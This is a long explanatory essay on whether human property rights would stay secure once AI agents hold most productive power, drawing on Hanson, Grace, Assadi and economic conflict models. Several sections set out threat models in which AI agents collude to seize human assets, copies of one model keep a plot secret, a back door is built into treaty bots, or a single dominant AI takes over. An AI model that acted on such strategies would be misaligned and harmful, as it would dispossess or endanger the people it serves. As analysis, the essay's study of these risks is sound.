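# Whether human property stays secure once AI agents hold most productive power

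## What a secure property claim is

AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over time and can work, trade or manage assets, may come to do nearly all productive work. Most people would then live on what they own or what a government pays them. Writers on AI disagree about whether either source of income would last once the people who depend on it have no power to defend it.

Ruth, a hypothetical woman in such an economy, owns a house and shares in companies staffed entirely by AI agents. The dividends pay for her food, electricity and doctors. Nobody offers her a job, because AI agents do every job better and more cheaply, and if she and everyone like her went on strike, no factory would slow down. She could not keep a stronger party out of her house if the police did not come. What stops stronger parties from taking the house and the shares?

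In the first essay of his series *Classical Liberal AGI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that humanity's entire stake in a future where AI agents hold most productive power depends on whether today's laws, contracts and property rights survive. This is also true for people who own no shares, since a government can tax AI agents and pay everyone a basic income only if they still operate inside its legal system.

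### Rights that depend on what others do

Ruth's ownership of the house has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) divides the ordinary title to a tangible thing into a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in, and a power to transfer the title. Philosophers and lawyers often call this a bundle of rights. Some theorists object to the image and think of ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing, in some cases because they believe the bundle image obscures how much property matters to a free society.

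Thinking of property as a bundle of rights is more useful for judging security, because a stronger party can take away some rights and leave the rest. Ruth could keep the title to her house but lose the power to sell it, or keep her shares but lose the votes attached to them. The encyclopedia's example is a building in a historic district, whose owner may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not replace it with a skyscraper. She still owns the building, but if public agencies made enough of the other decisions too, she would do little more than carry out their choices.

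All of these rights depend on how other people behave. The encyclopedia imagines a woman whose employees occupy her steel factory to keep it running against her wishes. She calls the police, who evict them, and she doesn't have to fight or pay for the eviction herself. Ruth relies on others in the same way to keep her house. She relies on them even more for her shares, which she cannot physically guard. Shares are entries in a register, and they have value only as long as the company pays the people listed and buyers accept transfers. Her house is vulnerable in a different way because she cannot move it, and the state where it stands largely shapes what rights her title gives her.

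*Economic Property Rights* (Barzel and Allen, 2023) distinguishes a legal property right, which is a person's authority under the law to make a choice about some thing, from an economic property right, which is the person's ability, "in expected terms", to make that choice. Security is therefore a probability, and it is nearly always below one because other people and nature interfere. Legal rights usually raise that probability, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for an economic right. A thief can use goods he does not legally own, and a person stopped by robbers in Central Park at night had a legal right to walk there. On this account, lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because they can expect less help from police and courts.

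The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that this tradition confuses possession, which is control of a resource, with property, which involves legally sanctioned rights. He seems to be right about how the words are used, since few people would say that a thief owns what he stole. But Ruth needs both control and legal rights. A deed that nobody honors would not secure her the use of her house, and she could not borrow against a house that she holds only because no one has yet taken it. Her property claim is a right, which others are expected to respect, to hold, use, sell and draw income from an asset, and it is secure to the degree that this expectation is sound.

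Ruth's case is also easy in that everybody knows what belongs to her. In *Generalized Disruption*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) discuss resources, such as online content and urban space, that often have poorly established property rights and that AI has made worth fighting over. Those conflicts are about who owns something, while the question about Ruth is whether her clear title holds.

### Weak owners and self-enforcing rules

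Ruth is a rentier, someone who lives on income from assets rather than work. Rentiers have long existed, but a whole population of rentiers who lack both coercive power and labor leverage would be new. Coercive power is the ability to impose losses on others by force. Labor leverage is the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold work that others need. An owner who has neither is a weak owner.

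Few people today could fight off an army, so most owners already have little power to defend their property by force. They do have leverage through their labor. But as a reader commenting on Patel's essay pointed out, a government needs people as its power base while their work dominates the economy, and in this scenario human work no longer does. Ruth may still have a vote, but the vote is also a right that others would have to keep honoring.

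If Ruth cannot enforce the rule that protects her, either some outside enforcer does it or the rule is self-enforcing, which means that each party with the power to break it does better by keeping it. The economist Lester Telser gave the idea an exact form. As Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, defines it, each party to such an agreement decides alone whether to go on, and stops if and only if

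*current gain from stopping > expected present value of the gains from continuing*,

where present value means what a stream of later gains is worth today. No outside party intervenes. Suppose that a firm run by AI agents could seize Ruth's shares and gain 10 at once. If its trading partners would then avoid it, and the lost business is worth 15 in today's terms, the firm leaves her alone. If the lost business is worth 5, it takes the shares.

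Someone other than Ruth has to impose the loss on the right-hand side. In an ordinary bargain the victim punishes the cheat by walking away, but nobody would lose anything if Ruth walked away. Any self-enforcing rule that protects her must therefore depend on what third parties would do to the taker, and they need a reason of their own to do it. Relying on an outside enforcer raises the same problem. If AI agents do the work of the police and the courts, they too need a reason to keep enforcing Ruth's title.

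### Four ways to end up with less

People who worry about Ruth often have different misfortunes in mind.

One way to lose property is outright seizure. Armed machines might force an owner out of her house, or a company might strike her name from its register and stop paying her. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, classes formal transfers of title and outright physical seizure as direct takings in its *Pink Series Sequel*, a guide to the protection of foreign investors.

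Property can also be taken lawfully, through a tax or a change in the rules. A legislature might tax idle shareholdings at 90 percent a year, or allow only owners who work in a company to receive its dividends. UNCTAD calls measures near this extreme "indirect expropriation". They permanently destroy an asset's economic value, or prevent the owner from meaningfully managing, using or controlling it, without physically taking it.

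In Ruth's case, expropriation means taking an owner's asset, by force or by a change of law, without full compensation. International lawyers also use the term for takings that are compensated. According to an OECD paper, customary law allows a state to expropriate a foreign investor if it acts for a public purpose, according to law, without discrimination and with compensation. If Ruth were compensated in this way, she would lose her house but remain roughly as rich as before.

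Ordinary taxation is harder to classify. UNCTAD lists non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest separately from indirect expropriation, even though the two can have similar effects. A one percent tax on everyone's wealth to pay for courts helps protect Ruth's claim, while a tax on rentiers alone that rises until it takes all their dividends is gradual expropriation. There is no sharp line between the two, but it helps to ask whether the rule applies to all owners on the same terms and whether it leaves the owner with anything of value.

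Dilution is a fall in an owner's share of total wealth because others' wealth grows faster, without anyone taking the owner's property. If Ruth's portfolio doubles while total wealth grows tenfold, she is twice as rich as before but holds a fifth of her former share.

Finally, prices can rise faster than her income. AI-run firms want land, electricity and water, and they may outbid human households for them. Her dividends then buy less each year even though they arrive on time, and in the worst case she can't afford food while still legally owning all her property.

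Only seizure and lawful taking are failures of security in the strict sense. Dilution and high prices can still leave someone unable to afford food, but the distinction matters for what an argument can prove. Showing that AI agents would never interfere with human titles would not rule out dilution or high prices. Nor does a forecast that the human share of wealth will shrink toward nothing show that anyone will steal. The gradual disempowerment thesis, on which people lose control of the economy and the state step by step without any single coup, draws on several of these outcomes.

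They can also affect one another. Suppose that data center developers bid up the price of land around Ruth's house, and her town taxes homes on their market value. Her tax bill triples, even though the rate stays the same and nobody has broken or changed a rule. Her dividends no longer cover the bill, so she has to sell.

### AI agents as owners, and AI agents as managers

Whether AI agents would have a stake in property law depends partly on whether they can own anything, so the cases where they can and cannot need to be considered separately.

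In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm, as corporations already can. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though the conflict would badly harm both. Small, repeated trades that benefit both sides would offer a way out. An AI agent that owns assets also has something to lose, because a court could take them away.

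In the other setting, AI agents run the firms and humans still own them on paper. Ruth could lose out without being robbed, because the AI agents that manage her company decide what it invests and what it pays out. Her claim is only as good as her ability to make them pay. Barzel and Allen use the term "residual" for whatever an activity leaves over after its costs. In their scheme, the economic right to the residual belongs to whoever can control it, whether or not that party is the legal owner. In that sense, AI agents could hold a great deal without legally owning anything. It is less clear that they would fear losing it as an owner does, since a law that protects legal titles doesn't protect their control.

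In the United States, present law allows only the second setting. AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) reported. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (April 2026) have enacted bans to keep it that way. Tennessee's act, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists with *HB 849* (2025), excludes artificial intelligence, software and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Because AI systems already had no rights, such laws mainly stop judges from recognizing any. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) surveyed these laws and similar bills and found that none had an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

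In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal to register copyright in a picture whose only listed author was a computer program. One reason the judges gave was that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the Copyright Act, and "Machines do not have property". The decision rested on the wording of the act and did not settle whether a legislature could let AI systems own things. The law on who can hold property has changed before. The judges noted that married women in the nineteenth century wrote works eligible for copyright while the law forbade them to own the copyrights.

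The enacted bans do not address whether AI agents can run a corporation, which is a legal person, and according to AI Frontiers, someone might set up such a company. A Missouri bill would also close that route. Didonna (2026) reported in March, in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, that the bill would bar AI systems from holding title to real estate, intellectual property and digital assets, and from serving as an officer, director or manager. Meanwhile, practice is moving toward AI management. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a startup founder who leaves AI agents to handle market research, the prototype and the investor pitch unsupervised, a case he calls non-hypothetical. He expects such agents to use contracts and sometimes the courts, even though they lack legal personhood.

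All this is still far from Ruth's economy. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi wrote in January 2026 that AI systems were nowhere near automating all jobs. Patel points out that humans own the computers and the capital and do the physical work. AI systems change by the month, so Assadi's judgment will need checking again soon.

### The two positions

Assadi, among others, thinks Ruth would be safe. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an earlier, similar view. The reasoning is that AI agents that own things and deal with one another would need secure property, and if they robbed human rentiers, each would have to consider that it might be robbed next.

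*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposing position. AI agents could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. On this view, humans would also have no leverage to object.

Both sides can grant that AI agents would want some law of property among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human societies need some property rules to avoid conflict, but that this need doesn't show which rules they must have. The same applies to AI agents, so the dispute is over whether the rules that suit them would still cover an owner like Ruth and, if so, whether her rights would still entitle her to the same things.

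No one can observe an economy in which AI agents hold most productive power, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models help establish when a strong party does better by holding back, given what it could take and what it would lose afterwards. Experiments test whether people and AI agents behave as the models predict when they can take from someone who cannot retaliate. Children, retirees and minority shareholders already own things they could not defend by themselves, though they live among humans who also have parents, grow old and hold shares. Some groups in the past kept their property for a time after losing their military or economic power, and others did not. Past expropriations offer the most direct test of the claim that seizing some owners' property would make the others fear being next. They can show whether owners who had lost nothing sold up, hid their assets and stopped investing,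 or carried on as before because they saw the victims as a special case.

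## The argument that a shared rule of law protects human owners

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out that people choosing a country to retire in look for company they like, low prices and protection from theft and violence, and care less about whether anyone there would hire them. They don't usually look for a country whose inhabitants are weak. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the two sides can trade. Once they are, humans would live on what Hanson calls their "retirement income" and would mostly need robots to respect their property.

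Hanson was answering experts who thought it very important to give robots the right values. He argues that Ruth can be safe even if nobody cares about her, as long as robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. But the comparison with retirement doesn't show that they would. A retiree whose new country starts confiscating foreigners' apartments can go elsewhere, and her own government may protest, but Ruth has no other economy to move to. Hanson also makes an exception for congestible goods, such as hiking trails, which get worse as more people use them. He would rather not have neighbors who want the same ones. Land and electricity raise a similar problem, because law-abiding robots could outbid Ruth for them.

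Hanson developed the idea in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to talk and work as that person would. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy of trillions of ems, which typically run about a thousand times faster than humans, while humans live comfortably on their investments. In the book, he suggests that ems may be reluctant to rob these humans if both depend on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems keep social ties to humans. Humans would also have allies in retired ems, whose minds have become too inflexible to compete and who live a slower life of leisure. These ems would want stability because wars and revolutions would endanger them too.

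The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib in June 2016 that ems live too fast for this to be reassuring. They would experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance per human year is around 40 percent. His figures imply about a hundred generations a year, since

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

To bring the yearly risk down to 1 percent, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.01 percent, one-fiftieth of Caplan's figure.

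Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the age of em lasts. This reply doesn't refute Caplan's calculation. The calculation's weakness is that it assumes every generation runs the same independent risk. If a law that has lasted fifty generations is harder to overturn than a new one, the total risk could stay well below 40 percent. Still, the same worry applies to any AI agents that think and act much faster than people. If they run at a thousand times human speed, property that stays secure for a century of their time is secure for about five weeks of Ruth's life.

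### Law as a commitment to defend whoever is attacked

Ems would think much like people and might be fond of them. AI agents might not be fond of people, so it matters which reasons for keeping the law apply to any agent and which apply only to humans. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, has tried to separate the two kinds of reasons.

Grace argues that law can protect even someone as weak as Ruth, because agents who together hold most of the power commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, and they do the enforcing. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. If there were only one robber and one victim, a stronger agent would seem to gain from taking Ruth's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever she would have produced with it, and she produces almost nothing once AI agents do everything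 better. But in a large group where no agent is stronger than all the rest together, a robber also has to reckon with everyone else.

This commitment is hard to break because a plotter has to win over a majority without anyone warning the rest, and everyone the plotter approaches risks punishment just for keeping quiet. If each recruit has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot, it stays secret 81 percent of the time with two recruits, but only about half a percent of the time with fifty (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Grace adds that a successful raid would make the next one easier to organize, so many of the raiders would have to fear being raided next. The risk of being reported and the fear of later raids would both deter plotters even if they felt no kindness toward their victims.

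Compassion and conformity may be unique to humans, or at least stronger in them. Grace therefore argues that the safety of elderly or left-handed people is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway. She suggests looking instead at groups many people would gladly rob, such as criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities. Her impression, which she says she hadn't researched extensively, is that these groups do lose property, sometimes under the guise of justice, but usually fare much better than they would without law. She thinks conformity could work either way, since it helps preserve the status quo but also makes people switch sides faster once enough others have.

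The risk of exposure deters legislation much less than it deters a conspiracy. Grace would count a statute that permitted theft from people of a particular nationality as a breach of law in her sense. But the people who propose such a statute break no existing law and need no secrecy, so they can campaign for years and count their supporters in public. A tax that gradually took all of Ruth's dividends could be enacted this way.

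### Owners with something to lose

Guive Assadi argues that AI agents would also have a reason to uphold the law because they would own property themselves. An agent that wants only paperclips might like to seize the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but a revolution could fail. It can work, invest and buy paperclips at little risk. If it can't win a revolution alone, it also needs other agents' property to be secure, because owners who expect to lose what they make stop making things for others to buy. As evidence, Assadi cites the collapse of the Soviet economy under War Communism, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and banned private trade.

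The argument doesn't require AI agents to like humans or buy anything from them. In Salib and Goldstein's proposal, by contrast, AI systems still want to hire people. Assadi also denies that property depends on human instinct. He notes that hunter-gatherers ridicule, shun and sometimes murder a skilled hunter who won't share his catch. He thinks secure property is a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to. If he is right, AI agents could maintain a system of property without sharing human feelings about it, though this alone doesn't show whether they would include humans.

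Assadi illustrates the point with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but he believes they leave that wealth alone mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

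Daniel Filan, in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that Alaskans differ from humans in an AI economy. Alaskans work, so robbing them would discourage useful production. They own guns and would inflict heavy losses on anyone who attacked them. They are also enough like other Americans that people in the other 49 states can imagine being in their position. Assadi replied that weak groups, such as insurgents, have often inflicted heavy losses on conquerors, but he didn't rely much on this point, and he later said that he was offering Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. That seems right, because Alaska has so many protections at once that its safety doesn't show which of them would be enough alone.

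Assadi argues that less capable AI agents would punish anyone who robbed Ruth. He expects AI agents with many levels of capability to divide the work among themselves. Filan imagined a workforce made up of 60 percent the most capable agents, 40 percent weaker ones and no humans. If the strongest agents robbed the humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages, because they too may become obsolete one day. The strongest agents would then have to pay more for labor, perhaps enough to make the robbery unprofitable.

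But Filan pointed out that the strongest agents could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A human conqueror can't do the same with captured land. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker agents could threaten to blow up their own data center. Filan thought this was an open question, because owners of very valuable computers would have reason to make them hard to break. Assadi also argued that the economy may always need small models for simple, repetitive jobs, so the strongest agents would gain little by destroying the current ones and having to replace them. The strongest agents might still prefer replacements that own nothing and never go on strike.

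The argument depends on AI agents owning property, but a company has little reason to pay for training an agent that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggests that developers could train AI agents to hand over most of what they earn, or that the law could entitle developers to a share. Filan objects that anyone who can train an agent to give its money away needs property rights much less for protection. Assadi expects this training to work on the first AI agents but thinks the values of later ones may drift, and he wants a property system in place by then.

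Dwarkesh Patel relies more on how AI agents enter the economy. He pictures thousands of firms gradually coming to employ both humans and AIs. Such a firm could in theory build its own civilization in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying power from humans. Firms that stayed within human law would therefore outcompete those that left. They would also pay tax, much as American workers do. According to Patel, an American with a six-figure income gives roughly a fifth of it to old people because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. He concedes that a 99 percent tax might change that person's mind.

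This gives AI-run firms a reason to obey the law while humans own what the firms need, but that reason weakens as the firms build their own factories and power plants. One reader commented on Patel's essay that the period of human leverage would probably be very short.

Jan Kulveit, who helped formulate the gradual disempowerment thesis, is more dismissive. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him mocking people who no longer believe their labor will always be valuable but are sure their AI shares will be, as though private property "will always be sacred and human". This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes secure property for granted, but it doesn't answer Assadi and Patel, who try to explain why AI agents would find it worthwhile to respect human property rights.

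*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that liberal institutions can govern the far future but will need updating, perhaps radically, to bring AI systems into the economic and political order. A radical update could keep property secure in general but still change what Ruth's shares entitle her to.

### One agent stronger than all the others

Grace and Assadi both accept that their reasoning fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together. Such an agent needs nobody's cooperation and has no reason to worry about how other owners will react.

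Assadi thinks that this could happen if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. To estimate the chance, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to their efficiency, and *r* is 2, then they work four times as fast once total research has doubled. The next doubling takes twice as much research, so they finish it in half the time, and progress explodes. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. Assadi thinks the odds that *r* is above 1 are about even, based on very noisy estimates. He still puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it lasted and the AI systems would have to produce all their own data. These are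 his personal guesses from January 2026.

In the interview he also estimated a 5 to 10 percent risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery even if AI agents receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worried most about a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly surpasses the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it.

Less than complete dominance could also be dangerous. Grace notes that if three agents together had as much power as everyone else combined, they would find a takeover easier to organize than millions of agents would. Counting firms, as Patel does, may therefore be misleading. A thousand companies that run on copies of one AI system are in effect a single agent if the copies act together.

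Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a more favorable possible case, in which several big AI companies are locked in a stalemate or many smaller institutions run open-source AI systems, so nobody could assemble a coalition of 51 percent of powerful actors to overthrow the government. Democratic rules would then survive, but Ruth might still lose her shares. The essay adds that voters who oppose wealth taxes today may be less generous toward immortal plutocrats who do no work.

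### Agents that coordinate almost perfectly

Assadi concedes that many separate AI agents would be as dangerous as a single dominant one if they could agree on anything without effort or risk. He thinks property rights exist to solve coordination problems, and such agents would have none. But he doubts that such agents will exist. According to bargaining theory, private information and the inability to make binding commitments can keep even fully rational parties from reaching a deal that would benefit both. People who expect AI agents to coordinate perfectly often assume instead that coordination fails because the parties aren't rational enough.

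Suppose two AI-run firms are considering seizing $100 billion of human land. How they split it depends on what each could take by fighting the other, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. One firm could prove its strength by revealing a flaw it has found in the other's defenses, but the other would then repair the flaw. Even if they agree to split the land equally, the stronger firm could later take the rest, and the seizure itself would have stripped authority from the courts that might have stopped it. The weaker firm can foresee this and refuse to take part. Members of a coalition that takes the land by passing a law have less to fear from each other, because the courts keep working and can enforce the split.

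The same obstacles make it harder for AI agents to punish a robber together. Ruth needs them to coordinate too poorly to agree to rob her, but well enough to punish anyone who robs her. The existing law helps her because each agent can expect the others to follow it without negotiating anything new.

AI agents might get around these obstacles in ways that people can't. Developers can log an AI system's training data and look at all its artificial neurons, and Filan expects this to help AI agents coordinate. To prove that it will keep a promise, one agent might let another examine its source code or its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior. Assadi answers that this would help only up to a point, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also considers treaty bots, AI systems that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party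 might secretly build in a back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

The ability to copy agents may matter more. The plot with fifty recruits almost always came to light because fifty agents decided separately whether to report it. If all fifty are copies of one model and respond alike, they all report the plot or none do, and it stays secret 90 percent of the time. Real copies would have different memories, assets and instructions, but even a partial tendency to decide alike would improve the plotters' chances.

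AI agents could coordinate imperfectly and still be so much better at it than humans that they leave humans out, as people leave out ants. Assadi, following Grace, says people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If they could, they might hire ants to clean pipes. Humans can understand offers, and Assadi compares them to a man selling ice cream on the beach, who may never understand how Amazon works but whose property Amazon leaves alone. Filan, however, suspects that useful future deals will involve ideas as far beyond humans as the joint-stock company is beyond ants. The ice cream seller also lives under a government that can enforce the law against Amazon, and Ruth would need something comparable to restrain the AI-run firms.

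Assadi says that his reasoning holds as long as AI agents have to predict one another's behavior from past behavior. An agent that has robbed humans then looks dangerous to everyone who deals with it. Simulation could give agents another way to predict behavior. Assadi said in the interview that before starting a business with someone, he would want to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud. If AI agents could reliably simulate one another, an agent that robbed Ruth could show its trading partners that it would never rob them, and they would have no reason to stop dealing with it.

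## Models of conflict, in which owners keep only what they can defend

Suppose AI agents found a way to rob Ruth without alarming one another. No court would step in and no trading partner would walk away from the robber, so she would keep only what she could defend herself. Economists have modeled property under these conditions since at least the 1950s, and many more have done so since about 1990. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer 2009, first published in 1995) finds the same problem among Chicago gangs during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals defending a territory.

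Most of these models use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort, so a side that spends 30 against 10 wins three times out of four. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* give a more general version:

p = a·xᵐ / (a·xᵐ + yᵐ)

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' efforts, and *p* is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict. If *m* is 2 instead of 1, a side that spends 30 against 10 wins nine times out of ten. The weight *a* measures how much the first side's effort counts compared with the second's.

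### Why the poorer side sometimes gains

Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller sides in a conflict often improve their position rather than lose everything to the strong. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. What both sides produce goes into a common pool, and the fighting determines how they split it. Heley (2022), also titled *The Paradox of Power*, reimplements the model in code.

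Suppose one side has 200 units of resources and the other has 100, their production adds together, and *a* and *m* are both 1. In equilibrium, each side puts 75 units into fighting. The richer side produces 125 and the poorer side 25, and they split the 150 equally. The poorer side began with a third of the resources but ends with half of the income, because it put three quarters of its resources into fighting while the richer side put in less than half. Hirshleifer thinks this helps explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor. The richer side increases its relative advantage only when conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith later tested *The Paradox of Power* in laboratory experiments.

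Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that a party has more power the less its resources are worth in production, other things being equal. Someone whose hour of work earns little gives up little by spending that hour fighting.

Ruth could spend every waking hour defending her house without losing wages, because nobody wants her labor. That would make her formidable if she fought as effectively as AI agents, but an hour of her fighting achieves very little against them. She is also fighting for less than the poorer side in Hirshleifer's model, because that side can win a share of what its rival produces and she is only trying to keep what she already has.

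Hirshleifer's paper on anarchy gives less reason to expect a weak party to hold out for long. Rivals can go on sharing resources without a ruler only if fighting isn't too decisive and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Advanced weapons could easily make fighting too decisive, and an owner who has to spend most of her dividends on guards may be left with too little to survive.

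### When one side's effort is nearly worthless

Suppose an AI-run firm wants Ruth's house, which is worth *V*. She spends *x* on defending it, the firm spends *y* on taking it, and *m* is 1. Her chance of keeping the house is then *ax*/(*ax* + *y*). Each side raises its spending until another dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of expected gain:

Ruth: aVy / (ax + y)² = 1

The firm: aVx / (ax + y)² = 1

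Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the two sides spend the same amount however unequal they are. It follows that

- Ruth keeps the house with probability a/(1 + a),
- each side spends aV/(1 + a)², and
- Ruth's expected gain after costs is (a/(1 + a))²V.

If the house is worth $1 million and *a* is 0.01, each side spends about $9,800. Ruth has roughly a 1 percent chance of keeping the house, which is worth $9,900 to her on average. After paying for the fight, she can expect $98, about 0.01 percent of the house's value, while the firm can expect $980,000. The table shows how quickly her position worsens as *a* falls. All amounts except her chance of keeping the house are percentages of *V*.

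| Weight of Ruth's effort (*a*) | Her chance of keeping the house | Spending by each side | Her expected gain after costs | The firm's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0.83% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.0098% | 98% |

Lack of money would hurt Ruth much less than ineffective effort. Suppose a dollar of her effort counted for as much as a dollar of the firm's, but she had only $10,000 to spend. By the formulas in the lecture notes, she would spend all of it and the firm would spend $90,000. She would keep the house one time in ten, and her expected gain after costs would be $90,000. That is about nine hundred times what she gets when she has enough money but her effort is a hundredth as effective as the firm's. So the paradox of power protects people who are poor, but does little for people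 whose effort is ineffective.

Nobody knows what *a* would be between humans and advanced AI agents, and 0.01 is only an illustration. Ruth could raise *a* by hiring AI guards, but guards strong enough to beat the firm could also take the house for themselves. If conflict were only slightly more decisive, with *m* above 1.01, she would spend more on fighting than she could expect to save, so she would do better to give up the house.

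The two sides could also make a deal and save the $19,600 they would otherwise spend on fighting. The firm would not accept less than the $980,000 it expects from a fight, so Ruth could get at most about $19,700 for a house worth a million. Even this deal would be hard to enforce, because the firm could take the house with a token effort if she stopped defending it. The lecture notes therefore conclude that peace is not self-enforcing in a contest of this kind.

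### Cheap defenses

In the models so far, attack and defense are the same kind of effort. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separate them into offensive weapons and fortifications. They examine whether there can be an equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and every claim to property is fully secure.

A weak owner could do very well in such a world. If a $1,000 lock forces a burglar to spend $50,000 on tools to steal $20,000 in jewelry, the jewelry is safe even if the burglar is much stronger than its owner. Encryption works somewhat like this, since making a good key takes very little computing and guessing it may take an impossible amount.

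But Ruth can't encrypt a house. A key might stop others from forging a transfer of her shares, but it couldn't make the company pay dividends. A robber could also threaten her until she gave up the key. And since AI agents would probably design both the locks and the tools for breaking them, she would have to trust whoever sold her the lock.

### The jungle

In Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), people are ranked by strength, and anyone can take what a weaker person has without losing anything in a fight. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker. The strongest person takes what they like best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

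In one example, there are as many houses as people, and each person can use only one. The weakest person therefore still has a house, though it is the one nobody else wanted, and she might be happy with it. If the strongest person loves a cottage that everyone else dislikes, the others lose nothing when that person takes it.

This depends on the assumption that everyone can consume only so much. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that without it the strongest agent gets everything. They defend the assumption by pointing to physical limits on consumption, leaving out the wish for ever more wealth as a source of status or influence. The defense is much weaker for AI agents, which could use more land and electricity to run more copies of themselves. Ruth might live comfortably on what agents with limited wants leave, but an agent that always wants more, like Assadi's paperclip maker, would leave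 her nothing.

Even agents with limited wants could harm a human owner by accident. Piccione warns, in his own remarks at the end of the paper, that the strongest agent may choose how to produce what it wants without considering what this leaves for others. For example, AI agents might be able to cool a data center equally well with seawater or a town's drinking water. If they don't care which they use, nothing in the jungle model stops them from choosing the drinking water.

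Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that, under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other division would help one person without hurting another. An economy can therefore be efficient while its weakest members have almost nothing. Economics courses often praise markets for their efficiency, and Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise meant to draw attention to the implicit message in that praise, so it would be a mistake to read the model as a forecast.

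Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, show that under slightly weaker assumptions, divisions that don't follow the order of choosing can also be stable. They trace this to the rule that a stronger agent takes from only one other agent at a time.

Peace in an AI-run economy would not prove that human property was secure, because humans might have stopped defending what they expected to lose. Rubinstein notes that when both sides know who is stronger, the strong can persuade the weak to give up their goods without resistance. In Skaperdas's model, too, the parties can cooperate while one dominates the other.

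### Making the asset worthless to a thief

An owner who is likely to lose a fight may still deter an attack if she can destroy most of what the attacker would gain. Suppose Ruth owns a $1 million robot workshop and can destroy 99 percent of its value if the firm takes it. Winning is still worth $1 million to her, but only $10,000 to the firm. In equilibrium she spends a hundred times as much as the firm, which exactly offsets her effort counting a hundredth as much. She spends $250,000, the firm spends $2,500, and each has an even chance of winning. Her expected gain after costs rises from $98 to $250,000. The firm's falls to $2,500, so even a small extra cost, such as a day of lost production, would make the attack unprofitable.

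Many conflict models treat the amount of destruction as fixed. *The Costs of Conflict* criticizes Grossman and Kim's paper, among others, for this assumption, because it makes a fistfight as destructive as a battle with tanks. When destruction depends on how heavily both sides arm, they lose more from conflict and are more likely to cooperate. But a stronger party has less reason to hold back if it can seize an asset with little destruction.

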